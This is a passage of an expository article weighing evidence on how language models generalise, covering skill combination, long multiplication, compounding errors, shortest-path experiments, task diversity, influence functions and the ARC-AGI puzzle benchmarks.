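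GPT-4 also graded the answers, and the researchers checked samples. An answer earned full marks only if it used every skill correctly, stayed on topic, made sense and kept to the length limit. When the best of three attempts counted, GPT-4 earned full marks on 94% of combinations of two skills, 52% of combinations of four and 29% of combinations of six. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta, earned full marks on 28% of combinations of two skills and 2% of combinations of three. Some models that ranked above it on a public leaderboard did worse on Skill-Mix, and the researchers took this as evidence that developers had prepared those models for the leaderboard.

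It is harder to establish that the combinations were new to GPT-4. Yu and colleagues estimated that RedPajama, a public collection of training text, has up to 50 billion sentences. That is slightly more than the 41 billion groups of four in the example above, so the number of groups alone does not prove that any are missing. It also matters how often the skills occur. Suppose that a skill appears in a fraction p_s of sentences and a topic in a fraction p_t, all independently. Among L sentences, the expected number with a given topic and k given skills is then

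p_s^k × p_t × L

The researchers removed the 17 most common skills and estimated that, for the remaining skills, p_s was at most 0.0144 and p_t at most 0.0022. This harder version of the test also gave no credit for a skill that the answer mentioned by name. The table compares GPT-4's scores on it with the limits calculated from these estimates. The limit for four skills follows from the same formula.

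| Skills combined | GPT-4, full marks | Expected training sentences per combination, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48% | 4.7 |
| 5 | 12% | 0.07 |
| 6 | 8% | 0.001 |

With five skills, at most about 7 combinations in 100 should have appeared in the training data. GPT-4 succeeded on 12 in 100, so at least 5 of those 12 were probably new. With six skills, nearly all the successes were probably new. With four, the calculation can't show that any were new, because an average combination could have appeared several times.

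OpenAI's training data may be larger than RedPajama. The argument for five skills would fail if it were twice as large, but the argument for six would fail only if it were about 80 times as large. The assumption that skills occur independently is more doubtful, because Yu and colleagues checked it only for pairs of skills, and writers who like one rhetorical device may well use several. The scores also come from no more than 100 combinations for each number of skills.

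Even if all the combinations were new, Skill-Mix only requires skills to be combined loosely. A metaphor and a fact about falling objects can sit in neighbouring clauses without either depending on the other. The test uses only skills the model should already know, so it can't show whether a model could handle a new one. It also doesn't show where the ability to combine skills comes from. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) approached that question by fine-tuning models on good answers that used one to three skills, then testing them with up to five, including skills left out of the fine-tuning data. The models learned to combine skills to some extent, so part of the ability may come from examples of combined skills.

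### Multiplication

Long multiplication is a stricter test, because each step uses the results of earlier ones. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at 0, and call them a_i and b_j. Each digit c_k of the answer, and the carry r_k into the next column, then follow from

s_k = the sum of a_i × b_j over all i + j = k

c_k = (s_k + r_(k−1)) mod 10

r_k = (s_k + r_(k−1)) / 10, rounded down

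For 49 × 27, the units column gives 9 × 7 = 63, so the digit is 3 and the carry is 6. The tens column gives 9 × 2 + 4 × 7 + 6 = 52, so the digit is 2 and the carry is 5. The last column gives 4 × 2 + 5 = 13, so the answer is 1,323. Each step is easy, but the tens digit depends on three products, and the middle digits of a longer answer depend on many more.

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. They also fine-tuned its predecessor, GPT-3, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Neither adding worked steps to the training examples nor continuing to train long after accuracy had levelled off changed this.

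Dziri and colleagues proposed that models match pieces of a calculation to similar pieces seen in training instead of learning the whole method. Some learned patterns do give part of the answer without the full calculation. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors. The researchers concluded that models can memorize single steps but fail to combine them into a correct chain, which directly challenges the recombination view.

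That result no longer holds for the strongest models when they can reason at length. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 solved 97.8% of multiplication problems on its maximal reasoning setting and 14.2% on its minimal one. The problems differ from those in *Faith and Fate*, so the scores do not measure progress directly, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 42.2% with maximal reasoning. But the gap between GPT-5's two settings suggests that the model can do the individual steps and combine them if it writes them out.

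Small models that have to answer at once still do badly. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, allowed five small models at most ten tokens per answer. Google's Gemma 4 E2B solved 40% of problems with two two-digit numbers and 2.6% of those with two three-digit numbers. When Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, it was off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 93% of the time, against 44% expected by chance. The model had apparently worked out something about the digit without determining the digit. The Gemma and Llama models did not show this pattern, possibly because they were too inaccurate.

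Models' errors also change with model size. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and found that the small ones did clearly better on multiplication problems that occur in training text than on others, much as Razeghi and colleagues had found in older models. The larger models had more trouble with carries, and their wrong answers were more often off by exactly a multiple of 10, up to 100. Someone who knows long multiplication but slips while doing it makes the same mistakes. Coverage in the training text therefore seems to explain the small models' results better than the large models'.

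Standard training may fail to find a method that a model's architecture can carry out. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined the internal computations of small transformers, the type of network behind large language models. After ordinary fine-tuning, the network did not combine all the products that each digit of the answer depends on. The same architecture did combine them when trained with implicit chain of thought, which starts with written steps and gradually removes them.

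### How errors compound

Dziri and colleagues also argued that small errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability p^n. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 90% of the time. A model can therefore fail most long problems even if it is able to do each kind of step and combine them.

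This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and never corrected. A model that checks its work can correct a mistake before later steps use it. If it corrects nine mistakes in ten, its effective accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%. A calculator prevents arithmetic errors, although the model may still enter the wrong numbers. If all the mistakes come from one difficult kind of step, the model will solve problems of any length that don't include it. But if one mistake makes others more likely, the model will do worse on long problems than the formula predicts.

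### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The effect of length was central to a public dispute in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of gradually increasing size. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, even when the prompt included the solution method. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their token limit.

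Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test did not distinguish reasoning ability from output length. Models had to list every move, and the longest lists exceeded their output limit. When he asked instead for a program that would print the moves for fifteen discs, models did well. In another of the Apple puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be together. Lawsen noticed that six or more pairs can't cross in a boat for three, yet the test had scored the models' answers to these unsolvable versions as failures.

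*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a rerun of the experiments, partly supported each side. When the researchers used only river puzzles that have solutions, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight discs, even when they could give the solution a few moves at a time. Eight discs take only 255 moves, so the output limit cannot be the whole explanation. Compounding errors might be, since a model that is right on 99% of moves would complete 255 in a row only about 8% of the time. The total score cannot show whether a model lacks the method or makes occasional slips in carrying it out.

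### Shortest paths on new maps

*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that can distinguish some of these causes. The task is to find a shortest path between two points on a grid with some connections blocked. Any stretch of a shortest path is itself a shortest path, so a long problem consists of short ones. The researchers first trained small transformers on random walks over all the maps, which taught them what locations are next to each other. They then fine-tuned the models on shortest paths in a single map. The models had to answer with a string of compass directions, without writing any working first.

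The best-trained model found a shortest path more than 90% of the time on maps that had not appeared in any shortest-path question. This is good evidence for recombination. The model had learned the layout of these maps from the random walks and had learned to find shortest paths on a different map, and it combined the two.

Paths longer than those in the fine-tuning data went much worse. The model solved 77% of paths with 21 to 30 steps and 53% of those with 31 to 40. To find out why, Tong and colleagues cut each long path into two halves, each within the trained range, and tested the halves separately. For paths of 31 to 40 steps, the model solved both halves 79.6% of the time. In those cases it solved the whole path only 58.9% of the time. In a further 6.1% of all cases, it solved the whole path despite failing on at least one half. The overall success rate is therefore

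0.796 × 0.589 + 0.061 = 0.530

If accumulated errors from the two halves were the only problem, the model should have solved about 80% of the whole paths. Tong and colleagues attribute the rest of the loss to instability when the model applies the same rule many times in a row. Another possible cause is that cutting the path gave the model a point on a shortest route, whereas on the full problem it had to find such a point itself.

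The researchers also varied the training data. With the same small number of examples, the model solved 94% of problems on new maps when each example was a different question, and 82% when there were fewer questions with 32 solutions each. The share of the map's locations that appeared in the questions limited how well the model could do. If that share was low, pairing the same locations in more ways did not make up for it, as one would expect if the model is limited by the parts it has learned. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on real mathematics problems gave a similar result. Its accuracy on one category rose from 70% to 82% when the training problems covered a wide range of operations, but only to 74% when they covered fewer operations with more problems for each.

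Training on a few paths slightly longer than the test paths largely fixed the failure on long paths. When paths of 32 or 34 steps made up about 1% of the training data, success on 30-step paths rose to nearly 90%. Adding many more paths of 22 or 24 steps helped little, and adding 80-step paths made the model worse.

Reinforcement learning kept the model stable in long training runs, where ordinary fine-tuning began to overfit, but it never beat the best fine-tuned model and led to the same kinds of error. Whether it can produce new strategies in large models is a separate dispute. Using more computation at test time, by sampling ten paths and keeping the shortest, raised the success rate at every length, but the rate still fell steeply as paths got longer. These small models could not write down a plan or check it, which is the kind of working that raised GPT-5's score on multiplication.

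### When a new combination is not new

A model can get an unseen combination of skills right without combining anything, if the combination gives the same result as one it trained on. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, studied chains of simple functions, or modules, that act on strings of letters. One module sorts the letters, and another returns the most frequent letter. For "banana", the two modules give "a" in either order, because sorting doesn't change which letter is most frequent, and sorting a single letter changes nothing. Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence.

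Their other concept, module coverage, is the extent to which each module appears in training in the same positions, and next to the same modules, as in the test. It is low if sorting always comes first in training and last in the test. The researchers measured the mismatch at each position by the Kullback-Leibler divergence

D = Σ P_test(t) × log(P_test(t) / P_train(t))

where the sum runs over the modules t, and P is how often a module occupies that position. D is zero when the frequencies match and grows as they move apart.

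Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers to apply chains of string functions, called modules. Direct models learned only the final output, while step-by-step models also learned the result of each module. One set of six modules replaced letters according to random tables, so different chains almost never computed the same function. On new chains of these modules, direct models scored 0%, even with only two modules, and step-by-step models were nearly perfect. Direct models did much better with a set of more ordinary string functions, but only because some test chains computed the same function as a chain in training. As the share of such test chains rose from none to all, the direct models' accuracy rose from near zero to about 80%. Gemma 3-1B, a pretrained model, showed the same effect after fine-tuning.

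The results depended heavily on how closely test chains could match training chains. When the researchers excluded test chains only if their outputs matched a training chain's on at least 95% of inputs, direct models scored 84%. When a match on 1% of inputs was enough for exclusion, accuracy fell to 4%. The semantic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's training data raise the same difficulty for real benchmarks, where nobody can apply such a strict filter.

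Poor module coverage hurt both direct and step-by-step models, and accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew. Zhao and colleagues' small models had seen each operation in few contexts, which may explain why they failed on new combinations even though they wrote out each step.

Pruthi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3-8B to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs for the same function, and only slightly otherwise. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern. The researchers do not claim that equivalence was the only cause, because they could not control for differences in length and structure among real programs.

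### Missing parts, length or joining

A model that fails a task requiring several skills may lack one of them, may make too many small errors along the way, or may be unable to combine skills it has. To tell these apart, an experimenter can test each skill alone, compare the results with the model's score on the whole task, and repeat this at several task lengths. If the model fails a skill tested alone, it lacks that skill. If it completes the whole task about as often as the product of the separate success rates predicts, accumulated errors explain the failures. If it succeeds less often than that, it has trouble combining the skills. The clearest example is the shortest-path study, which found that combining skills caused a large drop in performance in small models that could not write out their working.

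*Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (2025) used tasks that need one visual skill followed by one textual skill. It compared giving a model the whole task in one request with giving the same model two separate requests, where the experimenters included the first result in the second request. Models did worse with the single request. Both methods require the same skills, so the shortfall comes from combining them.

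For stronger models, the loss appears to be modest. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026) tested eight leading commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on skills alone and in tasks that combine several. Each model's accuracy fell by 4% to 10% in the mixed tasks, with the largest drop on planning. Accuracy fell even on logic, where the models were nearly perfect when tested on that skill alone. A missing skill cannot explain the drop on logic, but mixed tasks may also be longer, so some of it could come from accumulated errors.

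These comparisons do not show whether a combination is harder because it is new. An experimenter would have to keep the parts and the length the same and vary only whether the combination, or an equivalent one, had appeared in training. Pruthi and colleagues could do this because they generated all the data. When module coverage was good, their step-by-step models performed almost as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on the leading commercial models without access to the models' training data.

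## The view that diverse training produces general rules

The third view holds that variety in the training data explains why a model trained on sums would learn column addition, which works for any numbers, instead of memorizing the sums. A model can memorize a few hundred sums, but memorizing millions of different ones takes up more and more of its weights, and a shortcut that works for some sums gives wrong answers for others. Column addition is then the most compact way to predict the data, and it also works for sums that the data leave out. The recombination view does not explain why a model would learn such a rule, because it starts from skills that the model already has.

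If this is right, broad coverage is a cause of generality rather than an alternative to it. Proponents of this view can accept most of Howard's claims about how much the training data cover and disagree only about what models learn from those data.

The idea predates today's models. According to the essay *scaling hypothesis*, neural networks learn superficial patterns from small amounts of data, but richer and harder problems can force them "into true learning". *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021) adopts the similar working principle that large, diverse datasets matter more to generalization than clever model design.

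### Current advocates

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied the idea to reinforcement learning in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel repeated his objection that companies would not need to build so many training environments if their models could learn on the fly. Amodei replied that Anthropic does not aim to teach every skill through these environments, just as it does not try to show a model every possible sentence in pretraining. He said the company collects varied data "because we want to generalize".

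Amodei based this view on the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. As he remembers it, OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of fiction, and doing better on that collection did not help much with other kinds of text. Models began to generalize when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad sample of the web. He thinks reinforcement learning is repeating this step, moving from mathematics contests to programming and then to many other tasks. He also recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices. The model continued the list by doing a rough linear regression, although it had "never seen that exact thing before".

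He was speaking from memory about a product he sells, and he offered no measurements. Like Sutskever, he acknowledged that models need far more data than people do, but he guessed that this does not matter.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, similarly forecast that training across thousands of diverse environments would produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. They were writing for Mechanize, a company that builds training environments and would profit if they were right. They conceded that the abilities models gained from reinforcement learning at the time "generalize poorly", and blamed the small number of environments. DeepSeek-R1, for example, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years at five minutes each. They estimated that reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining would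 need roughly 10,000 years' worth of tasks.

Their main proposal for getting so many tasks was to have models re-create existing software from detailed specifications. But they doubted that variety within one field would be enough to automate all work, because a model trained this way might still be poor at management and planning outside software.

### How much variety is enough

Amodei's house-price example closely resembles a controlled experiment. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers to do linear regression from examples in the prompt. Each example consists of eight numbers x and a target y, where

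y = w · x + noise

The eight weights in w define the task. If the inputs described houses, each weight would be the amount one feature adds to the price, and a different town would have a different w. The prompt contains up to 16 examples from one task, and the transformer has to predict each target from the examples before it.

The researchers drew M weight vectors at random and used only those in training. They then tested the transformer on new vectors from the same bell-shaped distribution, and compared its predictions with those of two formulas. The first is the best possible method if the M training tasks are the only ones that exist. It averages their weight vectors, with more emphasis on those that fit the prompt:

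ŵ = Σ p_i w_i, where p_i ∝ exp(−E_i / 2σ²)

Here E_i is the total squared error of training task i on the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The second formula, ridge regression, is the best method if w can be any vector from the distribution. It ignores the training tasks and fits the weights to the examples directly:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X contains the inputs, y the targets, and I is the identity matrix.

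An example with one input variable shows how much the two formulas can differ. Suppose the training tasks are lines with slopes 1 and 4, and the new task is a line with slope 2. The prompt gives the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the correct output for an input of 3 is 6. Slope 1 has a total squared error of 5 on the two points, and slope 4 has 20. With σ² = 0.25, the value in the experiment, the first formula gives almost all the weight to slope 1 and predicts 3. Ridge regression gives a slope of 10 / 5.25, or about 1.9, and predicts 5.7.

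With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first formula, doing very well on the tasks it had trained on and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. To locate the change, Raventós and colleagues trained for longer on the same tasks. The extra training made the transformer more like the first formula when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ (16,384 and 32,768), and more like ridge regression when it was above. Above the threshold, more training on the old tasks therefore improved performance on new ones.

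This is surprising because the first formula gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks. Above the threshold, the transformer learned a more general method that scored worse on those tasks. Too little training is an unlikely explanation, since even the standard run included about 3,900 prompts for each of 32,768 tasks. The researchers suggest implicit regularization, meaning that the training process itself favours some solutions over others.

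The transformer also did better than a method that loosely matches each new task to similar old ones, which is how a defender of the coverage view might explain its success. Raventós and colleagues built this method by blurring the first formula, replacing each training task with a cloud of similar tasks, and they chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The threshold also grew slowly, to roughly 2¹⁵ tasks with 16 inputs and 2¹⁶ with 32. Filling the space of possible tasks with examples would have taken far more, because that space grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

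However, the new tasks were all linear regressions, with weights drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. Later work relaxed some of these conditions. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found a similar transition when the training tasks came from a more structured distribution, regardless of the test distribution. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found that the shift from memorizing to generalizing was very robust across several settings, including problems that involved drawing balls from urns.

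*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) represented each task as a point on a sphere and varied how much of the sphere the training covered. The researchers trained models on tasks from a cap around one pole and tested them on tasks near the opposite pole. The models succeeded once the cap extended about 120° from its centre, regardless of the number of dimensions. With smaller caps, they learned a method that worked only for tasks like those in training. At 120°, the test tasks were still about 55° from the nearest training task, so the models did not need very similar examples. But a cap of that size covers three-quarters of an ordinary sphere, so the training had to include most kinds of task.

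### Learning a pattern instead of its words

Regression experiments compare a model's predictions with a formula. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, also looked inside the network. They trained transformers from scratch to complete patterns of arbitrary words. In "dax wug dax, fep lom", the pattern is ABA, so the next word is "fep". In "dax wug wug, fep lom", the pattern is ABB, so the next word is "lom".

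In one version of the training data, half the words appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B. A model could then get every answer right without comparing any words. If the third word was an A word, it could give the first word of the second group, and otherwise that group's second word. Li and Webb reversed the roles in the test, so this shortcut always gave the wrong answer. Models with a vocabulary of 100 words failed the reversed test, although they were nearly perfect on ordinary test prompts. Models with larger vocabularies passed it, even though they could have used the same shortcut in training.

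To locate the mechanism, Li and Webb copied internal activity from a prompt with one pattern into a prompt with the other. The paired prompts had the same third word, so any effect of copying activity at that word had to come from the pattern, not the word. The effect came from three attention heads in the first layer. Attention heads are parts of a transformer that pass information between positions in the text, and these three connected the third word to its earlier match in each prompt.

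Li and Webb used a second intervention to measure how much the model's answers depended on such a representation. They averaged the network's activity at the third word over many ABA prompts, did the same for ABB prompts, and added the difference to the activity on a new prompt, leaving its words unchanged. If the model represents the pattern separately from the words, its answer should switch to the one the other pattern requires. When models first reached 95% accuracy, the answer switched in 0% of cases with a vocabulary of 50 words, 5% with 100 words, and nearly 100% with 500 or more. With 100 words but ten patterns instead of two, it switched in 95% of cases.

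Li and Webb used two million different training prompts at every vocabulary size, so the amount of data does not explain the effect of vocabulary. With 50 words, about 11 million prompts are possible, and the training data contained 18% of them. With 10,000 words, it contained about one in ten billion. The models therefore learned the pattern most readily when their training covered the smallest share of the possible prompts. This is the study's clearest evidence that variety does something besides covering more of the possible prompts.

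Models with small vocabularies, and so less varied training, also developed the mechanism if training continued long after they reached high accuracy. With a 50-word vocabulary, a transformer with about 0.5 million parameters had the mechanism by the time its accuracy levelled off, but one with 86 million did not. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut. Networks without attention also developed a representation that passed the second intervention, although they took about twice as long to learn the task.

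The tests changed the words but not the patterns, so they do not show that a model could follow a pattern missing from its training. Other researchers have found that large language models have heads that infer the pattern and heads that apply it to new words. Li and Webb's transformers had only the first kind.

### More varied programs

Voigt and colleagues studied a harder task, in which a small transformer receives 1,000 input-output pairs and must write a program that produces them. The programs are arithmetic expressions with one input and up to six operations. Two programs can behave identically but differ in structure, as x × (x + x) and x × x + x × x do. The researchers therefore made three training sets of a million programs each. One varied the programs' structure as much as possible, another varied their behaviour, and the third varied both. The table gives the percentage of problems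 the models solved on the first attempt.

| Training programs varied in | Test varied in both | Test varied in behaviour | Test varied in structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 15.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| Behaviour | 9.9 | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| Both | 19.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 |

Training on programs with varied behaviour gave the best score on the matching test, but only about 10% on the other tests. Training on programs varied in both behaviour and structure gave about 19% on every test. The training sets were the same size, so the increase from 10% to 19% came from the choice of programs, as the diversity view predicts. The improvement over training on varied structure alone was smaller, and training on both still left about four problems in five unsolved.

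The table covers only density shifts. Voigt and colleagues also tested support shifts, in which the programs were entirely outside the training range. Accuracy stayed at 13.1% when the programs' behaviour was unfamiliar, but fell from 18.8% to 13.0% when their structure was unfamiliar. The latter gap widened with larger models. Each time the researchers multiplied the computation by the same factor, accuracy rose by only roughly the same amount. The models could apparently use familiar structures for new purposes but had trouble producing new structures.

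Voigt and colleagues themselves favour an explanation closer to the coverage view. On the out-of-distribution tests, the problems that models solved were closer to the training data than those they failed, a pattern the researchers call "fuzzy behavioral retrieval". They attribute the success of the most varied training set to the fact that it contained a similar program for almost any test problem. Adding variety also reduced the distance to the test problems, so the experiment cannot separate this explanation from the possibility that the models learned more general rules. The models also had at most eight layers and wrote their programs without intermediate reasoning.

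### Tracing answers to documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for general rules in much larger models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, from the company Cohere. They wanted to know which training documents contribute to an answer. The direct method would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see what changes, but this is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. They instead estimated each document's influence with the formula

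influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability the model assigns to its answer, and L is its loss on document d. Each ∇ shows how a quantity changes with the weights, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. A document has a large positive influence if counting it more heavily in training would make the answer much more probable.

For each model, the researchers ranked a sample of five million pretraining documents by influence for each of 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved simple math, such as two-step sums, linear equations, and the slope of a line through two points. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

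For the reasoning questions, many influential documents showed how to do the calculation. A text or program that computes a slope as (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁) was among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers. The models therefore seem to have learned a procedure they apply to new numbers.

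Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models could instead be relying on rare documents missing from the sample of training data they examined. They think this unlikely, partly because the sample contained documents with steps of the answers to 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and these had little influence. Questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly did not share influential documents. The method also relies on several approximations and ignores fine-tuning.

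Even if the procedural explanation is correct, it shows only limited generality. Documents that influenced slope questions mostly did not influence other kinds of question in the same way. A model may need few examples of a particular slope calculation but still need documents that explain slopes. In that case, the training data would need to cover procedures rather than individual problems, which is close to the recombination view. Programming text may be an exception, because it was heavily overrepresented among the influential documents for all the reasoning tasks. Ruis and colleagues ask whether models can learn several tasks from it at once.

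Two later studies relate to this result, but neither repeats the experiment. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning data and found that mathematics and programming examples help models in the other field too, especially hard mathematics problems and easy programming problems. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) collected procedures from existing solutions and let models look them up during a test, which improved results in mathematics, science and coding. This shows that models can use such procedures, but not that they learn them in pretraining the way Ruis and colleagues propose.

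### From small models to large ones

The clearest evidence for general rules comes from small models trained on artificial data, while the evidence from large models is less direct. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) connects the two by training ordinary language models on abstract data, generated by simple procedures, before the usual text, code or mathematics. This improved the later training in several domains, including in the larger models tested. The abstract data shared no subject matter with the later material, so the benefit probably did not come from similar examples.

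An earlier study, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), found that different kinds of procedural data improved different reasoning abilities. Training on abstract procedures therefore seems to teach separate, widely useful skills rather than one general ability to reason.

A large language model has much more room to memorize than the models in these experiments, so it may need more variety before it learns a general rule. In the regression experiment, the smaller transformer needed only between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks to pass the threshold, and making it wider or deeper raised that number. In the pattern-completion experiment, a small network learned the rule sooner than a large one when variety was low. The effect of size may level off, however, because widening the larger regression model did not raise its threshold. Large language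 models also train on far more varied data.

Nobody can count the tasks in a language model's training data and compare the total with a threshold, because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks. If thresholds exist for language, there may be a different one for each family of tasks. A model might then have a general rule for adding in base 10, which is common in its training data, but not for adding in an arbitrary base. This would explain why GPT-4 did so much worse in base 9. However, a defender of the view could explain any failure by claiming that the training was not varied enough.

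A fair test must fix the amount and kind of variety in advance. Experimenters could train models on the same number of sums from either a few number bases or many, then test them on a base left out of both sets. The left-out base would need to be equally similar to the nearest base in each set. If the more varied training gave no advantage, and this held for other families of tasks, it would count strongly against the view. At a larger scale, the forecast by Barnett and colleagues would fail if developers trained models in thousands of diverse environments and scores on new kinds of task did not improve.

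## Learning unfamiliar puzzles and games

Puzzles and games with invented rules are a fairly direct test of the three views, because a model's training data can't describe rules that were invented after its training ended. The model has to work them out from a few examples or by playing. The best-known tests are the three versions of ARC-AGI, which grew out of Chollet's 2019 paper and are now run by the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded. Leading models scored close to zero when versions 1 and 3 were new, but have since done very well on all three. The dispute is over whether the models got better at learning new rules or whether their developers trained them on similar puzzles.

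### How the grid puzzles work

In versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The grids have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the puzzles require only basic ideas about objects and geometry that people already have, and no two puzzles share a rule.

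Here is a made-up puzzle on a small grid, where each digit stands for a colour and 0 is empty.

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
0 3 0     0 0 0      4 0 0     0 0 0      0 0 6     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0      0 0 5  →  4 0 0      0 0 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 3 0      4 0 0     4 0 5      2 0 6     ? ? ?
```

The first example fits several rules. The 3 might have fallen to the bottom, moved down two rows, or changed places because the whole grid turned upside down. The second example rules out the last two, because moving everything down two rows would push the 5 off the grid, and turning the grid upside down would leave it unchanged. Falling explains both examples, with the upper 4 landing on the lower one. In the test grid, the upper 6 therefore lands on the lower 6 and the 2 stays where it is, so the rows of the answer are 0 0 0, 0 0 6 and 2 0 6.

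The puzzle relies on ideas everyone knows, such as that things fall. It is new only because the solver must work out which idea applies from only two or three examples.

### From 5% to above 90%

In the first public competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the private version 1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, going from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Two methods then raised scores quickly. One was test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on a puzzle's own examples before the model answers, and which reached 53.5% in the 2024 competition. The other was the long written reasoning of models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. As of March 2026, models without such reasoning still did poorly on version 1.

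ARC Prize released version 2 in March 2025. It has the same format as version 1, but a puzzle may combine several rules or steps, and people take about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. The best entry in that year's competition solved 24%, using a 4-billion-parameter model, synthetic puzzles and test-time training. ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model at the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 37.6%. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on version 2 and 97.5% on version 1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

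ARC Prize suspects that part of this progress came from targeted training. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, have it solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, so keeping the test puzzles secret offers little protection. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper cites as evidence ARC Prize's test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt presented grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers.

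The model had clearly trained on ARC material. But the public puzzles have been online since 2019, so it could have learned the colour code from ordinary web pages. Knowing the code also does not help to solve a puzzle. The incident therefore can't show how much of Gemini's score came from targeted training.

A small specialised model gives a better idea of what such training can achieve. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the technology company Cognizant, describes a transformer with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data alone. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The developers recoloured, rotated, reflected and enlarged the grids to get more examples, and gave the model the row and column of every cell. The model solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in version 1, where a puzzle counted as solved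 if either of the model's two best answers was correct. It solved about 17% on version 2. Combining eight such models raised the figures to about 80% and 22%.

A high score on version 1 is therefore weak evidence of general ability, since a model that has never seen an English sentence can get one. However, the coverage view does not explain the whole result, because the training data included the examples from the evaluation puzzles, though not the test answers, so the model could learn each puzzle's rule by adjusting its weights. It also used hand-written checks to discard impossible answers. The low score on version 2 suggests that this method does not work on harder rules, but a large company could train a much larger model on far more puzzles. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the 90% came from such training.

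### Games without instructions

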